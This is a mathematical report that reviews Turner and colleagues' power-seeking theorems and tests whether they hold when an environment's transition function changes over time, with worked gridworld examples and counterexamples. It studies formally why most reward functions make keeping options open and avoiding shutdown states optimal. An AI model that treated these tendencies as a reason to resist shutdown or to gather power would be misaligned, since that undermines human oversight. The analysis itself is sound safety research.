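# Power-seeking theorems when the environment's transition function changes over time

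## What the power-seeking theorems prove when the environment is fixed

The power-seeking theorems describe what good decisions have in common across many different goals. In an environment with suitable symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open. The original theorems assume that the environment's rules never change. The question is which of them still hold when the rules change from one step to the next, and whether counting an agent's options is still meaningful.

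The theorems grew out of an informal argument called instrumental convergence. Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that agents with very different final goals would converge on the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help with nearly any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019; published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021) proved a version of this claim for a standard model of sequential decisions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the argument from optimal agents to a much wider class of decision procedures.

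### States, policies and visits

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model with a finite set of states $\mathcal S$, a finite set of actions $\mathcal A$, and a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state for each state and action. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. $T$ also doesn't change over time, so an action taken in a given state has the same probability of leading to each next state at step 5 as at step 5,000.

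A reward function $R$ assigns a number to every state, and the agent receives that number at each step it spends there. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces later rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to each state. Turner and colleagues consider deterministic, stationary policies, which always give the same action in the same state. In a fixed MDP, this restriction does not lower the best achievable return, since every reward function has at least one optimal policy of that kind.

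In a small example, an agent at a start state $s_0$ can go left into a hall $h_L$ or right into a hall $h_R$. The left hall has one exit, to room $L$. The right hall has two, to rooms $R_1$ and $R_2$. Once inside a room, the agent stays there forever. The halls ensure that the agent reaches its room at the same time step whichever way it goes.

The visit distribution of a policy records how much discounted time the agent spends in each state. Write $\mathbf e_s$ for the vector with a 1 in the entry for state $s$ and 0 elsewhere. Starting from $s$ and following $\pi$, the visit distribution is

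$$\mathbf f^{\pi,s}(\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb E[\mathbf e_{s_t}].$$

Its entries sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so multiplying by $1-\gamma$ turns it into a vector whose entries sum to one. In the one-room/two-room example there are just three of these vectors from the start state:

$$\mathbf f_L=\mathbf e_{s_0}+\gamma\,\mathbf e_{h_L}+\tfrac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}\mathbf e_L,\qquad \mathbf f_{R_i}=\mathbf e_{s_0}+\gamma\,\mathbf e_{h_R}+\tfrac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}\mathbf e_{R_i}\quad(i=1,2).$$

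If $\mathbf r$ lists the rewards of all the states, then the value of a policy at $s$ is the dot product $V_R^\pi(s,\gamma)=\mathbf f^{\pi,s}(\gamma)^\top\mathbf r$. The optimal value $V_R^*(s,\gamma)$ is the largest such product over the set $\mathcal F(s)$ of all visit distributions available from $s$. This makes the theorems possible because it reduces the environment to a finite set of vectors, so comparing two actions means comparing two subsets of that set.

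Some of the vectors are never strictly better than all the others. For example, if an agent can alternate between two neighbouring rooms or stay in either, alternating is never strictly better than staying in the room with the higher reward. Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution non-dominated if it is the unique best choice for at least one reward function and discount rate, and write $\mathcal F_{\mathrm{nd}}(s)$ for the set of these. All three vectors in the earlier example are non-dominated, since a reward of 1 in any one room and 0 everywhere else makes the route to that room the only optimal one.

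### POWER

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by averaging optimal value over a distribution $\mathcal D$ of reward functions (with bounded rewards, so that the average exists):

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V_R^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it cannot control. The factor in front divides by the total discounted weight of all later steps, $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so that the measure stays bounded as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

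Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution on $[0,1]$. An agent in the left hall can only go to $L$, whose expected reward is 1/2, so the left hall has POWER 1/2. An agent in the right hall can choose the better of two rooms. The right hall therefore has POWER 2/3, the expected maximum of two uniform draws, at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. An action seeks more POWER than another if the expected POWER of the state it leads to is at least as high, so going right seeks more POWER than going left.

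When the agent is patient ($\gamma$ near 1), moves it can reverse barely change its POWER. If all rewards lie between $b$ and $c$, and each of two states can reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most $(c-b)(1-\gamma)$. For such an agent, only moves it cannot undo can change POWER much.

POWER also assumes an agent that knows its environment and plans perfectly. One policy available to you picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues give an example with an astronomically large set of actions. One branch leads to two final states that are easy to find, while the other leads to three, two of which can each be reached by only one action. POWER is higher on the second branch, but an agent that hasn't found those two actions does better on the first. For such agents, Turner and colleagues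 define a variant of POWER relative to the policies the agent has worked out.

POWER also depends on $\mathcal D$. If $\mathcal D$ puts all its probability on the reward function that gives a reward of 1 in room $L$ and 0 elsewhere, the left hall has POWER 1 and the right hall has POWER 0. To claim that one state has more power than another, we therefore need a way to account for different reward functions without favouring any one of them.

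### Orbits and the copy condition

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that can be made by permuting its rewards among the states. With six states and six different rewards, the orbit has 720 members. A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, formed by the same permutations. A single reward function is the special case in which the distribution puts all its probability on that function.

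For two quantities $g_1$ and $g_2$ that depend on the distribution, such as the POWER of two different states, Turner and colleagues write $g_1\ge_{\text{most}}g_2$ when every $\mathcal D$ in the class under study satisfies

$$\big|\{\mathcal D'\in\mathrm{Orbit}(\mathcal D):g_1(\mathcal D')>g_2(\mathcal D')\}\big|\;\ge\;\big|\{\mathcal D'\in\mathrm{Orbit}(\mathcal D):g_1(\mathcal D')<g_2(\mathcal D')\}\big|.$$

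The orbit tendency $g_1\ge_{\text{most}}g_2$ means that, within each orbit, at least as many members put $g_1$ strictly ahead as put $g_2$ strictly ahead. "Most" slightly overstates this, because the inequality also holds when an orbit splits evenly or consists entirely of ties. If $g_1\ge_{\text{most}}g_2$ and $g_2\ge_{\text{most}}g_3$, it does not follow that most members rank all three in that order, because the members that agree with the first comparison may not be the ones that agree with the second.

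The tendency comes from a symmetry between sets of visit distributions. Let $\phi$ be a permutation of the states that is its own inverse, so it swaps some pairs of states and leaves the others alone. If rearranging the entries of every vector in a set $X'$ according to $\phi$ gives vectors that all lie in a set $X$, then $X$ contains a copy of $X'$, which is called the copy condition. When this condition holds and a reward function strictly favours the smaller set $X'$, the permuted reward function strictly favours the larger set $X$, provided that no third option interferes.

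In the one-room/two-room example, let $\phi$ swap $h_L$ with $h_R$ and $L$ with $R_1$, leaving $s_0$ and $R_2$ fixed. This permutation turns $\mathbf f_L$ into $\mathbf f_{R_1}$, so the right-hand set $\{\mathbf f_{R_1},\mathbf f_{R_2}\}$ contains a copy of the left-hand set $\{\mathbf f_L\}$. The left-hand set cannot contain a copy of the right-hand set, because it has only one vector and the copy would have two different ones.

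The copy condition requires more than right leading to more rooms. If we remove the left hall, going left puts the agent in $L$ at once, and the left-hand vector becomes $\mathbf e_{s_0}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\mathbf e_L$. (This variant is worked out here and is not in the papers.) This vector has two non-zero entries and each right-hand vector has three, so no permutation turns one into the other. The copy condition therefore fails at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, even though right still leads to two rooms and left to only one. It fails because the condition compares whole schedules of visits, including their timing, and not just which rooms the agent can reach.

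### The theorems of 2021

Proposition 6.6 of Turner and colleagues concerns POWER. If $\mathcal F(s)$ contains a copy of $\mathcal F_{\mathrm{nd}}(s')$, then

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)\;\ge_{\text{most}}\;\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s',\gamma)\quad\text{for all }\gamma\in[0,1],$$

over all bounded distributions. If $s$ also has a non-dominated visit distribution that lies outside the copy, the reverse tendency is false for $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1. The two halls meet both conditions.

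Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, $a$ and $a'$, available in a state $s$. Let $F_a$ be the set of visit distributions from $s$ for policies that take $a$ there, and define $F_{a'}$ the same way for $a'$. Both parts of the proposition assume that $F_a$ contains a copy of $F_{a'}$, and each part adds its own requirement.

1. If the agent cannot return to $s$ after taking $a'$, then $a$ tends to seek more POWER: $\mathbb E[\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s_a,\gamma)]\ge_{\text{most}}\mathbb E[\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s_{a'},\gamma)]$ for all $\gamma\in[0,1]$, where $s_a$ and $s_{a'}$ are the states that follow the two actions.
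2. Suppose that from $s$ the agent can get to the states reachable after $a$ or $a'$ only by taking, at $s$, one of those two actions or an equivalent one (an action with identical transition probabilities). Then $a$ tends to be optimal: $\mathbb P_{\mathcal D}(s,a,\gamma)\ge_{\text{most}}\mathbb P_{\mathcal D}(s,a',\gamma)$ for all $\gamma\in[0,1]$. Here $\mathbb P_{\mathcal D}(s,a,\gamma)$ is the probability that a reward function with distribution $\mathcal D$ has an optimal policy taking $a$ at $s$.

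The second requirement prevents other actions from affecting the comparison. If a third action could also lead into room $L$, swapping the rewards of $L$ and $R_1$ would change that action's value too, which might then exceed the values of both actions being compared. As before, the result has a strict version: if $F_a$ contains a vector outside the copy that is non-dominated among everything available from $s$, the reverse tendencies are false for $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1.

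All of this holds at the example's start state, $s_0$, because the agent never returns there, it has only two actions to choose from, and the route to $R_2$ supplies the extra vector. So going right tends both to seek POWER and to be optimal.

How often it is optimal depends on what the halls are worth. Give the two halls equal rewards and let the three rooms have independent uniform rewards. Right is then optimal exactly when the best of the three rooms is on the right, which has probability 2/3 at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. Let the halls have independent uniform rewards as well, and the agent must weigh one step in a hall against all the later steps in a room. With $c=\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, right is optimal when

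$$R(h_R)+c\max\{R(R_1),R(R_2)\}\;\ge\;R(h_L)+c\,R(L).$$

For $\gamma$ up to 1/2, this has probability $\frac12+\frac c6-\frac{c^2}{20}$. This formula was derived for this report and appears in neither paper. The probability is 1/2 for an agent that cares only about the next step and rises to 37/60, or about 0.62, at $\gamma=1/2$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the halls matter less and less, and the probability approaches 2/3.

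Turner and colleagues concede that the symmetries behind these two propositions are hard to satisfy, because most environments lack the regular timing they require. They therefore prove a second group of results for agents that maximise average reward over an infinite horizon, the case $\gamma=1$, where rewards received before the agent settles into its long-run behaviour don't affect the average.

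We now compare recurrent state distributions (RSDs), which give the long-run share of time that a policy spends in each state: $\lim_{\gamma\to1}(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf f^{\pi,s}(\gamma)$. From the start of the example there are three, $\mathbf e_L$, $\mathbf e_{R_1}$ and $\mathbf e_{R_2}$, all of which give the halls zero weight. $\mathrm{RSD}(s)$ denotes the set of all RSDs from state $s$, and $\mathrm{RSD}_{\mathrm{nd}}(s)$ denotes those that strictly maximise average reward under some reward function.

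Theorem 6.13 takes two subsets $D$ and $D'$ of $\mathrm{RSD}(s)$ and needs two conditions. $D$ must contain a copy of $D'$. And no state that carries weight in $D$ or $D'$ may carry weight in any other member of $\mathrm{RSD}_{\mathrm{nd}}(s)$. Then

$$\mathbb P_{\mathcal D}(D,\text{average})\;\ge_{\text{most}}\;\mathbb P_{\mathcal D}(D',\text{average}),$$

where each side is the probability that some member of the set is optimal for average reward. If $D$ has a member in $\mathrm{RSD}_{\mathrm{nd}}(s)$ outside the copy, the reverse tendency is false. With $D=\{\mathbf e_{R_1},\mathbf e_{R_2}\}$ and $D'=\{\mathbf e_L\}$ both conditions hold, and they go on holding if we take away the left hall, the change that broke Proposition 6.9. For six different rewards on the six states, 480 of the 720 permutations make right optimal on average and 240 make left optimal.

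Corollary 6.14 is the special case that bears on shutdown. A 1-cycle is a state in which some action keeps the agent where it is with certainty; a terminal state is one in which every action does. Suppose $\mathbf e_x$ and $\mathbf e_{s'}$ are two different members of $\mathrm{RSD}(s)$, so that the agent can settle permanently in either $x$ or $s'$. Then

$$\mathbb P_{\mathcal D}\big(\mathrm{RSD}(s)\setminus\{\mathbf e_x\},\text{average}\big)\;\ge_{\text{most}}\;\mathbb P_{\mathcal D}\big(\{\mathbf e_x\},\text{average}\big),$$

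and if there is a third state where the agent can settle, the reverse tendency is false. No copy condition appears, because swapping $x$ and $s'$ always does the job.

In the example, this corollary applies equally to $L$, $R_1$ and $R_2$. Agents tend not to end up in any given one of the three rooms because there are two others. The corollary does not rule out visits, so a robot that tends not to idle forever in the middle of a room may still cross it. Shutdown differs because designers usually model it as a terminal state. An agent that enters a terminal state cannot leave, so a tendency not to end up there is a tendency not to enter at all. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man. If a ghost is about to catch the player on the left, most reward functions over the game's states make it average-optimal to go another way, whatever the game's own score rewards.

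### Procedures other than optimal choice

None of the theorems so far covers an agent that chooses badly, or partly at random. Turner and Tadepalli found that the result does not depend on optimality. They consider any function $f(X\mid\theta)$ that gives the probability of an outcome in the set $X$ when the decision procedure has parameter $\theta$. The parameter could be a reward function or anything else whose entries one can permute.

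The procedure is simply retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if a single permutation $\phi$ reverses every preference for $A$:

$$f(B\mid\theta)<f(A\mid\theta)\;\Longrightarrow\;f(A\mid\phi\cdot\theta)<f(B\mid\phi\cdot\theta)\quad\text{for every }\theta.$$

Proposition 3.4 states that a simply retargetable procedure has the orbit tendency, meaning that in every orbit, at least as many parameters favour $B$ over $A$ as favour $A$ over $B$.

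The 2021 paper had left open whether much larger option sets produce correspondingly stronger tendencies. If going right leads to 500 times as many options, is right better for 500 times as many reward functions? For that one needs several permutations at once. A procedure is $n$-fold retargetable from $A$ to $B$ when, for each orbit, there are permutations $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$ with these properties: each turns every $\theta$ in the orbit that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$; the result is always a parameter that the problem allows; and two different permutations never produce the same result, even from different starting parameters. Theorem 3.6 then gives the $n$-fold tendency,

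$$\big|\{\theta'\in\mathrm{Orbit}(\theta):f(B\mid\theta')>f(A\mid\theta')\}\big|\;\ge\;n\,\big|\{\theta'\in\mathrm{Orbit}(\theta):f(B\mid\theta')<f(A\mid\theta')\}\big|.$$

It follows that in every orbit at least a fraction $n/(n+1)$ of the parameters put $B$ ahead of $A$ or level with it.

The one-room/two-room example has $n=2$ when the halls have equal rewards and only the rooms' rewards are permuted. Suppose the rooms have rewards 10, 5 and 0, which Turner and Tadepalli use in a Pac-Man example with one deadly outcome and two others. These rewards can be assigned to the rooms in six ways.

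| Reward of $L$ | Reward of $R_1$ | Reward of $R_2$ | Optimal first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right |

Four rows favour right and two favour left. Swapping the rewards of $L$ and $R_1$ in the top row gives the third row, and swapping those of $L$ and $R_2$ gives the fourth. The same two swaps turn the second row into the fifth and sixth. Each row that favours left is therefore paired with two rows that favour right, and these four rows are all different.

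The factor of two depends on leaving the halls out of it. If the halls' rewards take part in the permutations and $\gamma$ is below 1, the swap that carries $\mathbf f_L$ to $\mathbf f_{R_1}$ must also exchange the halls, and that wrecks $\mathbf f_{R_2}$, which passes through the right hall. Only the one-fold guarantee is left. The probability of 37/60 at $\gamma=1/2$, which falls short of 2/3, confirms that the stronger claim really is false there. (This check, too, is made here.)

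Turner and Tadepalli prove the $n$-fold tendency for a whole family of decision rules. They require $B$ to contain $n$ copies of $A$, with each permutation leaving the other copies alone and leaving the full menu of options, $C$, unchanged as a set. The rules are:

- choosing an optimal option, or choosing at random among the optimal ones;
- choosing the worst option;
- Boltzmann choice, which picks each option with probability proportional to $e^{u/T}$, where $u$ is its expected utility and $T$ a temperature;
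- drawing $k$ options at random and taking the best of them;
- satisficing, which picks at random among the options that meet a threshold;
- quantilizing, which picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the options.

These rules all depend only on the expected utilities of the available options, and a further theorem in the same paper covers any such rule. An agent that tries to do as *badly* as possible also goes right in four of the six cases, since the worst room is usually on the right. A Boltzmann chooser with $T=1$ follows the optimal agent closely. It goes left with probability 0.993 when $L$ has the 10, and right with probability 0.993 when $L$ has the 5.

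Satisficing behaves differently from the other decision rules. With a threshold of 3, two of the three rooms are always acceptable. In two of the six permutations, $L$ has the 0 and both acceptable rooms are on the right. In the other four, there is one on each side, and the agent is equally likely to go either way. Turner and Tadepalli say that two-thirds of the permutations strictly favour the larger set under this rule, as under the others, but their own figures give two for the larger set, none for the smaller and four ties. The theorem still holds, because it counts only strict preferences and two is at least twice zero. But a formal tendency can be weak, since it can hold even when most of an orbit is indifferent.

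Some procedures are not retargetable, such as one that always goes left whatever its parameter. A training method may also fail to be retargetable because it explores poorly. Turner and Tadepalli consider Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms and scarce reward. DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any of the reward functions they consider, so permuting the rewards cannot redirect it. An algorithm that explores well can be redirected, and so it tends to leave the first room.

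Theorem 3.6 does not include a transition function. The environment matters only when someone applies the theorem, because they must then show that the larger option set contains copies of the smaller one.

### What the counts measure

The theorems count each reward function in an orbit once. Turner and colleagues note that some may be likelier than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Converting a count to a probability therefore requires an assumption. The natural one is symmetry, meaning that any assignment of utilities to outcomes is exactly as likely as each of its permutations. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses symmetry to express ignorance about an agent's final goals. Under a symmetric distribution the count and the probability agree, so four of the six permutations in the three-room example correspond to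 a probability of 2/3.

Without symmetry, right can be optimal in most rows of the table and still be unlikely to be optimal. Suppose the designers want the agent in room $L$ and mostly succeed, so that each of the two rows with $L$ on top has probability 0.45 and the other four share the remaining 0.1. Right is then optimal with probability 0.1, even though it is still optimal in four of the six rows. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes this gap between count and probability central to his criticism of the theorems. He argues that an agent maximises the values it has, not permutations of them.

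The counts also don't measure how much reward is at stake. A reward function that gives $R_1$ a hundredth more than $L$ counts for right as much as one that gives it a thousand times more. One can work out what each side is worth in the example (again a calculation made here). If the rewards in the rooms are independent and uniform, an agent that can choose from all three gets 3/4 per step on average in the long run. Closing off the left reduces this to 2/3, a loss of 1/12, while closing off the right reduces it to 1/2, a loss of 1/4. By that measure, the right side is worth three times as much as the left, though it is optimal only twice as often.

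POWER is an average of values, so it takes account of size and can disagree with the counts. In the example, the right hall's POWER and the probability that right is optimal are both 2/3, but this coincidence depends on the uniform distribution. If each room's reward instead has probability $x^2$ of lying below $x$, the right hall's POWER rises to 4/5 while the probability stays at 2/3. In another small environment, Turner and colleagues find that the two measures rank the actions in opposite orders as $\gamma$ approaches 1. One action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 but is optimal with probability only 1/3, while the other leads to a state with POWER 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3.

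## Where the proofs depend on unchanging transitions

Turner and Tadepalli's counting theorem remains true in a changing environment, but the copy condition can fail. Neither of the two power-seeking papers includes a version for transitions that change over time. Unless credited to a paper, the extensions below are derived here from the published proofs.

### An MDP with dates

In a time-varying MDP, the transition function can change over time, so $T_t(s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$. The states, actions, reward function and discount rate stay fixed. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Allen, 2025) studies a broader model in which rewards and discount rates may also vary.

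When transitions change over time, a policy is a sequence $\pi=(\pi_0,\pi_1,\dots)$ with one rule for each date, because the best action in a state can depend on the date. Chen and Allen tested this in a small gridworld with changing dynamics. Ordinary Q-learning, which learns a single value for each state-action pair, failed to find the optimal policies, while versions that track the date succeeded.

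The visit distribution from state $s$ at date $t$ is

$$\mathbf f_t^{\pi,s}(\gamma)=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,\mathbb E\big[\mathbf e_{s_{t+k}}\mid s_t=s\big],$$

and $\mathcal F_t(s)$ is the set of these vectors over all date-dependent policies. The optimal value $V_t^*(s,\gamma)$ is again the largest dot product of a vector in this set with the reward vector. It satisfies

$$V_t^*(s,\gamma)=R(s)+\gamma\max_a\,\mathbb E_{x\sim T_t(s,a)}\big[V_{t+1}^*(x,\gamma)\big].$$

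POWER acquires a date in the same way:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_t(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V_t^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

If the transitions are constant, POWER defined with date-dependent policies equals the original POWER, because such policies cannot raise the optimal value in a fixed MDP. Turner and colleagues rely on that fact in their proof of Proposition 6.9, but it is false when the transitions change over time.

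### The pairing proof

Take two sets of visit distributions, $A$ and $B$, and a reward vector $\mathbf u$. Write $M_X(\mathbf u)$ for the value of the best option in a set $X$, that is, the maximum of $\mathbf x^\top\mathbf u$ over $\mathbf x\in X$. Let $\phi$ be a permutation of the states that is its own inverse, and $\mathbf P$ its matrix. Suppose that $\phi$ maps $A$ into $B$, and that $\mathbf u$ strictly favours $A$. Then

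$$M_B(\mathbf{Pu})\;\ge\;M_{\phi\cdot A}(\mathbf{Pu})\;=\;M_A(\mathbf u)\;>\;M_B(\mathbf u)\;\ge\;M_{\phi\cdot A}(\mathbf u)\;=\;M_A(\mathbf{Pu}).$$

From left to right, the steps are:

1. $B$ contains the copy $\phi\cdot A$, so the best option in $B$ is at least as good as the best in the copy.
2. Permuting the options and the rewards together leaves every dot product unchanged.
3. By assumption, $\mathbf u$ favours $A$.
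4. $B$ still contains the copy, now judged by the original rewards.
5. Permuting both again turns $\phi\cdot A$ back into $A$ and $\mathbf u$ into $\mathbf{Pu}$. This works only because $\phi$ is its own inverse.

The two ends of the chain show that the permuted reward function strictly favours $B$. The permutation sends different reward functions to different reward functions, so each member of an orbit that favours $A$ is paired with a different member that favours $B$, which is the orbit tendency. The proof for POWER uses the same chain but averages each maximum over a distribution of reward functions.

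When the agent has options outside $A$ and $B$, an option counts as optimal only if it is the best in the whole set of options, $C$. Suppose that under $\mathbf u$ some member of $A$ is optimal and no member of $B$ is. If $\phi$ maps $C$ to itself, then $M_C(\mathbf{Pu})=M_C(\mathbf u)$, and the chain gives

$$M_B(\mathbf{Pu})\ge M_A(\mathbf u)=M_C(\mathbf{Pu}),\qquad M_A(\mathbf{Pu})\le M_B(\mathbf u)<M_C(\mathbf{Pu}).$$

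So after the permutation, $B$ contains an optimal option and $A$ does not. Turner and Tadepalli require $\phi$ to map all of $C$ to itself. Turner and colleagues use a weaker condition, in which they first remove the members of $B$ outside the copy and $\phi$ must preserve only what remains. The one-room/two-room example needs this weaker condition when the permutation includes the halls, because swapping the halls turns the route to $R_2$ into one that passes through the left hall and ends in $R_2$, which no policy can follow.

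The result is false without some such condition. Ignoring the halls, suppose left leads to $L$, right leads to $R_1$, and a third action leads to a route that spends nine-tenths of its discounted time in $R_1$ and the rest in $R_2$. Swapping $L$ and $R_1$ turns the left option into the right one, but turns the third into something the agent cannot do. Of the six ways to assign the rewards 10, 9 and 0 to the rooms, three make left optimal, two make right optimal and one makes the third action optimal. Right is an exact copy of left but is optimal less often, because the third action is best in one of the three assignments where right is better than left.

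This argument uses the transitions only to determine which vectors belong to $A$, $B$ and $C$, so it also holds for an environment that changes at every step.

### One permutation for every date

The copy condition concerns whole futures, so it would help to be able to check it one date at a time. Compare two actions, $a$ and $a'$, in state $s$ at date $t$. Suppose there is a permutation $\phi$, its own inverse and leaving $s$ in place, such that:

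- taking $a$ at date $t$ gives the mirror image of taking $a'$, meaning $T_t(s,a)=\mathbf P\,T_t(s,a')$;
- at every later date $k$, for each state $x$ where the agent could then be after taking $a'$, and each action $b$, there is an action $\tilde b$ with $T_k(\phi(x),\tilde b)=\mathbf P\,T_k(x,b)$.

Any policy that starts with $a'$ then has a mirror image that starts with $a$. Whenever the original policy takes $b$ in $x$, the mirror policy takes $\tilde b$ in $\phi(x)$. If $\mathbf d_k$ is the original policy's probability distribution over states at date $k$, the mirror policy's distribution is $\mathbf P\mathbf d_k$, by induction on $k$. Adding up the dates gives

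$$\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,\mathbf P\mathbf d_k\;=\;\mathbf P\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,\mathbf d_k .$$

The right-hand side is the permuted visit distribution of the original policy. The options after $a$ therefore contain a copy of the options after $a'$, and the pairing proof applies. So $a$ tends to lead to states with more POWER at date $t+1$. If no other option interferes, $a$ also tends to be optimal.

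The symmetry only has to cover the states the agent can reach after $a'$. In the example, suppose $L$ and $R_1$ each have a trapdoor to the same inescapable cellar, and both trapdoors open on the same irregular schedule. Then going right still tends to be optimal at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. $R_2$ can change in any way, since going left never leads there.

Date-dependent policies also change the side conditions of Proposition 6.9. The POWER result no longer requires a ban on returning to $s$ after $a'$, because a date-dependent policy can choose a different action on its return, while a stationary policy would have to take $a'$ again. The result about optimal actions requires a stronger assumption than before, because an agent could now begin with a third action, return to $s$, and only then take $a$. Assuming that no policy beginning with a third action ever visits a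 state that $\phi$ moves is enough to rule out interference.

All of this requires the same permutation at every date. If the permutation $\phi_k$ changed from date to date, we could not take $\mathbf P$ outside the sum, and the result would generally not be a permuted visit distribution.

The following change to the example shows what then goes wrong. Going left still takes the agent through a hall to $L$ for good. Going right takes it to $R_1$, where it must stay until the environment moves it to $R_2$ for good. From then on, the right hall leads directly to $R_2$. Let the stay in $R_1$ last $m$ steps, with $\gamma^m=\frac12$, so that each right-hand room gets half of the discounted time. (At $\gamma=1/2$ the agent spends one step in $R_1$.) If the transitions are frozen at any date, the agent chooses between one room on the left and one on the right. Swapping the two halls, along with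 $L$ and $R_1$ before the move or $L$ and $R_2$ after it, is a symmetry, so left and right win equally often in every orbit of each frozen environment.

They do not in the actual environment. If the halls have equal rewards, the agent compares the reward of $L$ with the average of the other two. Each row of the table covers two of the six assignments.

| Reward of $L$ | Rewards 10, 9, 0 | Rewards 10, 1, 0 |
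|---|---|---|
| highest | 10 against 4.5: left | 10 against 0.5: left |
| middle | 9 against 5: left | 1 against 5: right |
| lowest | 0 against 9.5: right | 0 against 5.5: right |

The rewards 10, 9 and 0 favour left in four of the six assignments, and the rewards 10, 1 and 0 favour right in four of the six. An orbit tendency must hold in every orbit, so there is no tendency towards left or right. The direction favoured in each orbit depends on whether the middle reward is above or below the average of the other two.

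The failure still occurs when the rewards of all six states, including the halls, are permuted. If one state has reward 1 and the others 0, right is better in three cases and left in two, with one tie. If one state has reward 0 and the others 1, left is better in three cases and right in two.

POWER does not distinguish between the two halls if the rewards are independent and uniform. An agent in either hall has no choices left to make, so both halls have POWER 1/2.

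### Infinitely many policies

With six states and two actions, there are 64 stationary policies. Over ten dates there are $64^{10}$ date-dependent policies, more than $10^{18}$, and over an infinite horizon there are infinitely many. The published proofs take maxima over finite sets, so we need to check which steps still hold when the set of policies is infinite.

The weak tendency still holds when transitions change over time. The pairing proof requires each set to contain a best option, which it always does when $\gamma<1$. Two policies that agree on their first $n$ decisions have visit distributions whose entries differ by at most $2\gamma^{n+1}/(1-\gamma)$ in total. Distant decisions therefore have little effect on the visit distribution, and a standard compactness argument shows that some policy attains the maximum. Chen and Allen likewise list the existence of a deterministic optimal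 policy among the results for their broader model. The orbits remain finite because they come from permuting states, and the number of states is still finite.

Decision rules that count or sum over options can be undefined when there are infinitely many options. A Boltzmann chooser, for example, divides by a sum with one term for every option, and that sum is infinite if the options have bounded utility. Turner and Tadepalli point out that their counting theorem does not assume a finite environment, but they did not see how to apply it to partially observable processes with infinitely many states.

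The strict results, which say that the reverse tendency is false, depend more heavily on finiteness. They use non-dominated options, each of which is uniquely best for some reward function. In a finite set, such an option beats every other by at least some positive margin, so it is also best for all sufficiently similar reward functions. A continuous distribution with independent, identically distributed rewards therefore gives it a positive probability of being optimal.

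In an infinite set the margin can disappear. Suppose that at every date the agent can either go to state $Y$ or gamble, landing in $X$ with probability $q_t$ and in $Z$ otherwise. Let $q_t$ approach 1/2 from both sides without ever reaching it. If $X$ is worth 1, $Y$ 0 and $Z$ $-1$, the unique best policy is to gamble exactly when $q_t>1/2$. If $X$ is worth even slightly more, the agent should also gamble at some late dates when $q_t$ is just below 1/2. The original policy is optimal only when the average of the rewards of $X$ and $Z$ exactly equals the reward of $Y$, which has probability zero under a continuous distribution.

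To repair the proof for POWER, it is enough to find one reward function for which the best option in $B$ is strictly better than the best in the copy of $A$. The value of the best option changes continuously with the rewards, so $B$ also has the strictly better option for all nearby reward functions. With independent, identically distributed, continuous and bounded rewards, the larger set then has strictly higher expected value. Such a distribution is the only member of its orbit, so the reverse tendency is false.

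For optimality, it is enough that some reward function ranks a surplus option first, a member of $A$ second, and every other non-surplus option lower. In the original example, rewards of 10 in $R_2$, 5 in $L$ and 0 elsewhere do this.

Turner and colleagues require only that a surplus option be uniquely best for some reward function. For Theorem 6.13, their result on average reward, this condition is too weak even in a fixed environment. Suppose left leads permanently to room 1 with probability 0.9 and to room 2 with probability 0.1, while right offers a choice between the reversed lottery and the certainty of room 2. Swapping the rooms maps the left option into the right-hand set and leaves the certainty of room 2 as a surplus option, which is uniquely best whenever room 2 has the higher reward. But left is optimal exactly when room 1's reward is at least as high as room 2's, and right is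 optimal exactly when room 2's is at least as high as room 1's. Every orbit therefore splits evenly, so the reverse tendency also holds, contradicting the strict part of the published theorem. The strict part of the shutdown corollary still holds, because with three places to settle we can always give a surplus one the highest reward and the one being avoided the second highest.

A proof relating different discount rates also depends on unchanging transitions. Turner and colleagues show that, in a fixed MDP, an option that is uniquely best for some reward function at one discount rate is uniquely best for some reward function at every other rate strictly between 0 and 1. Their proof constructs the new reward function from the states' optimal values. Under drift, those values also depend on time, so a reward function that depends only on the state generally cannot reproduce them.

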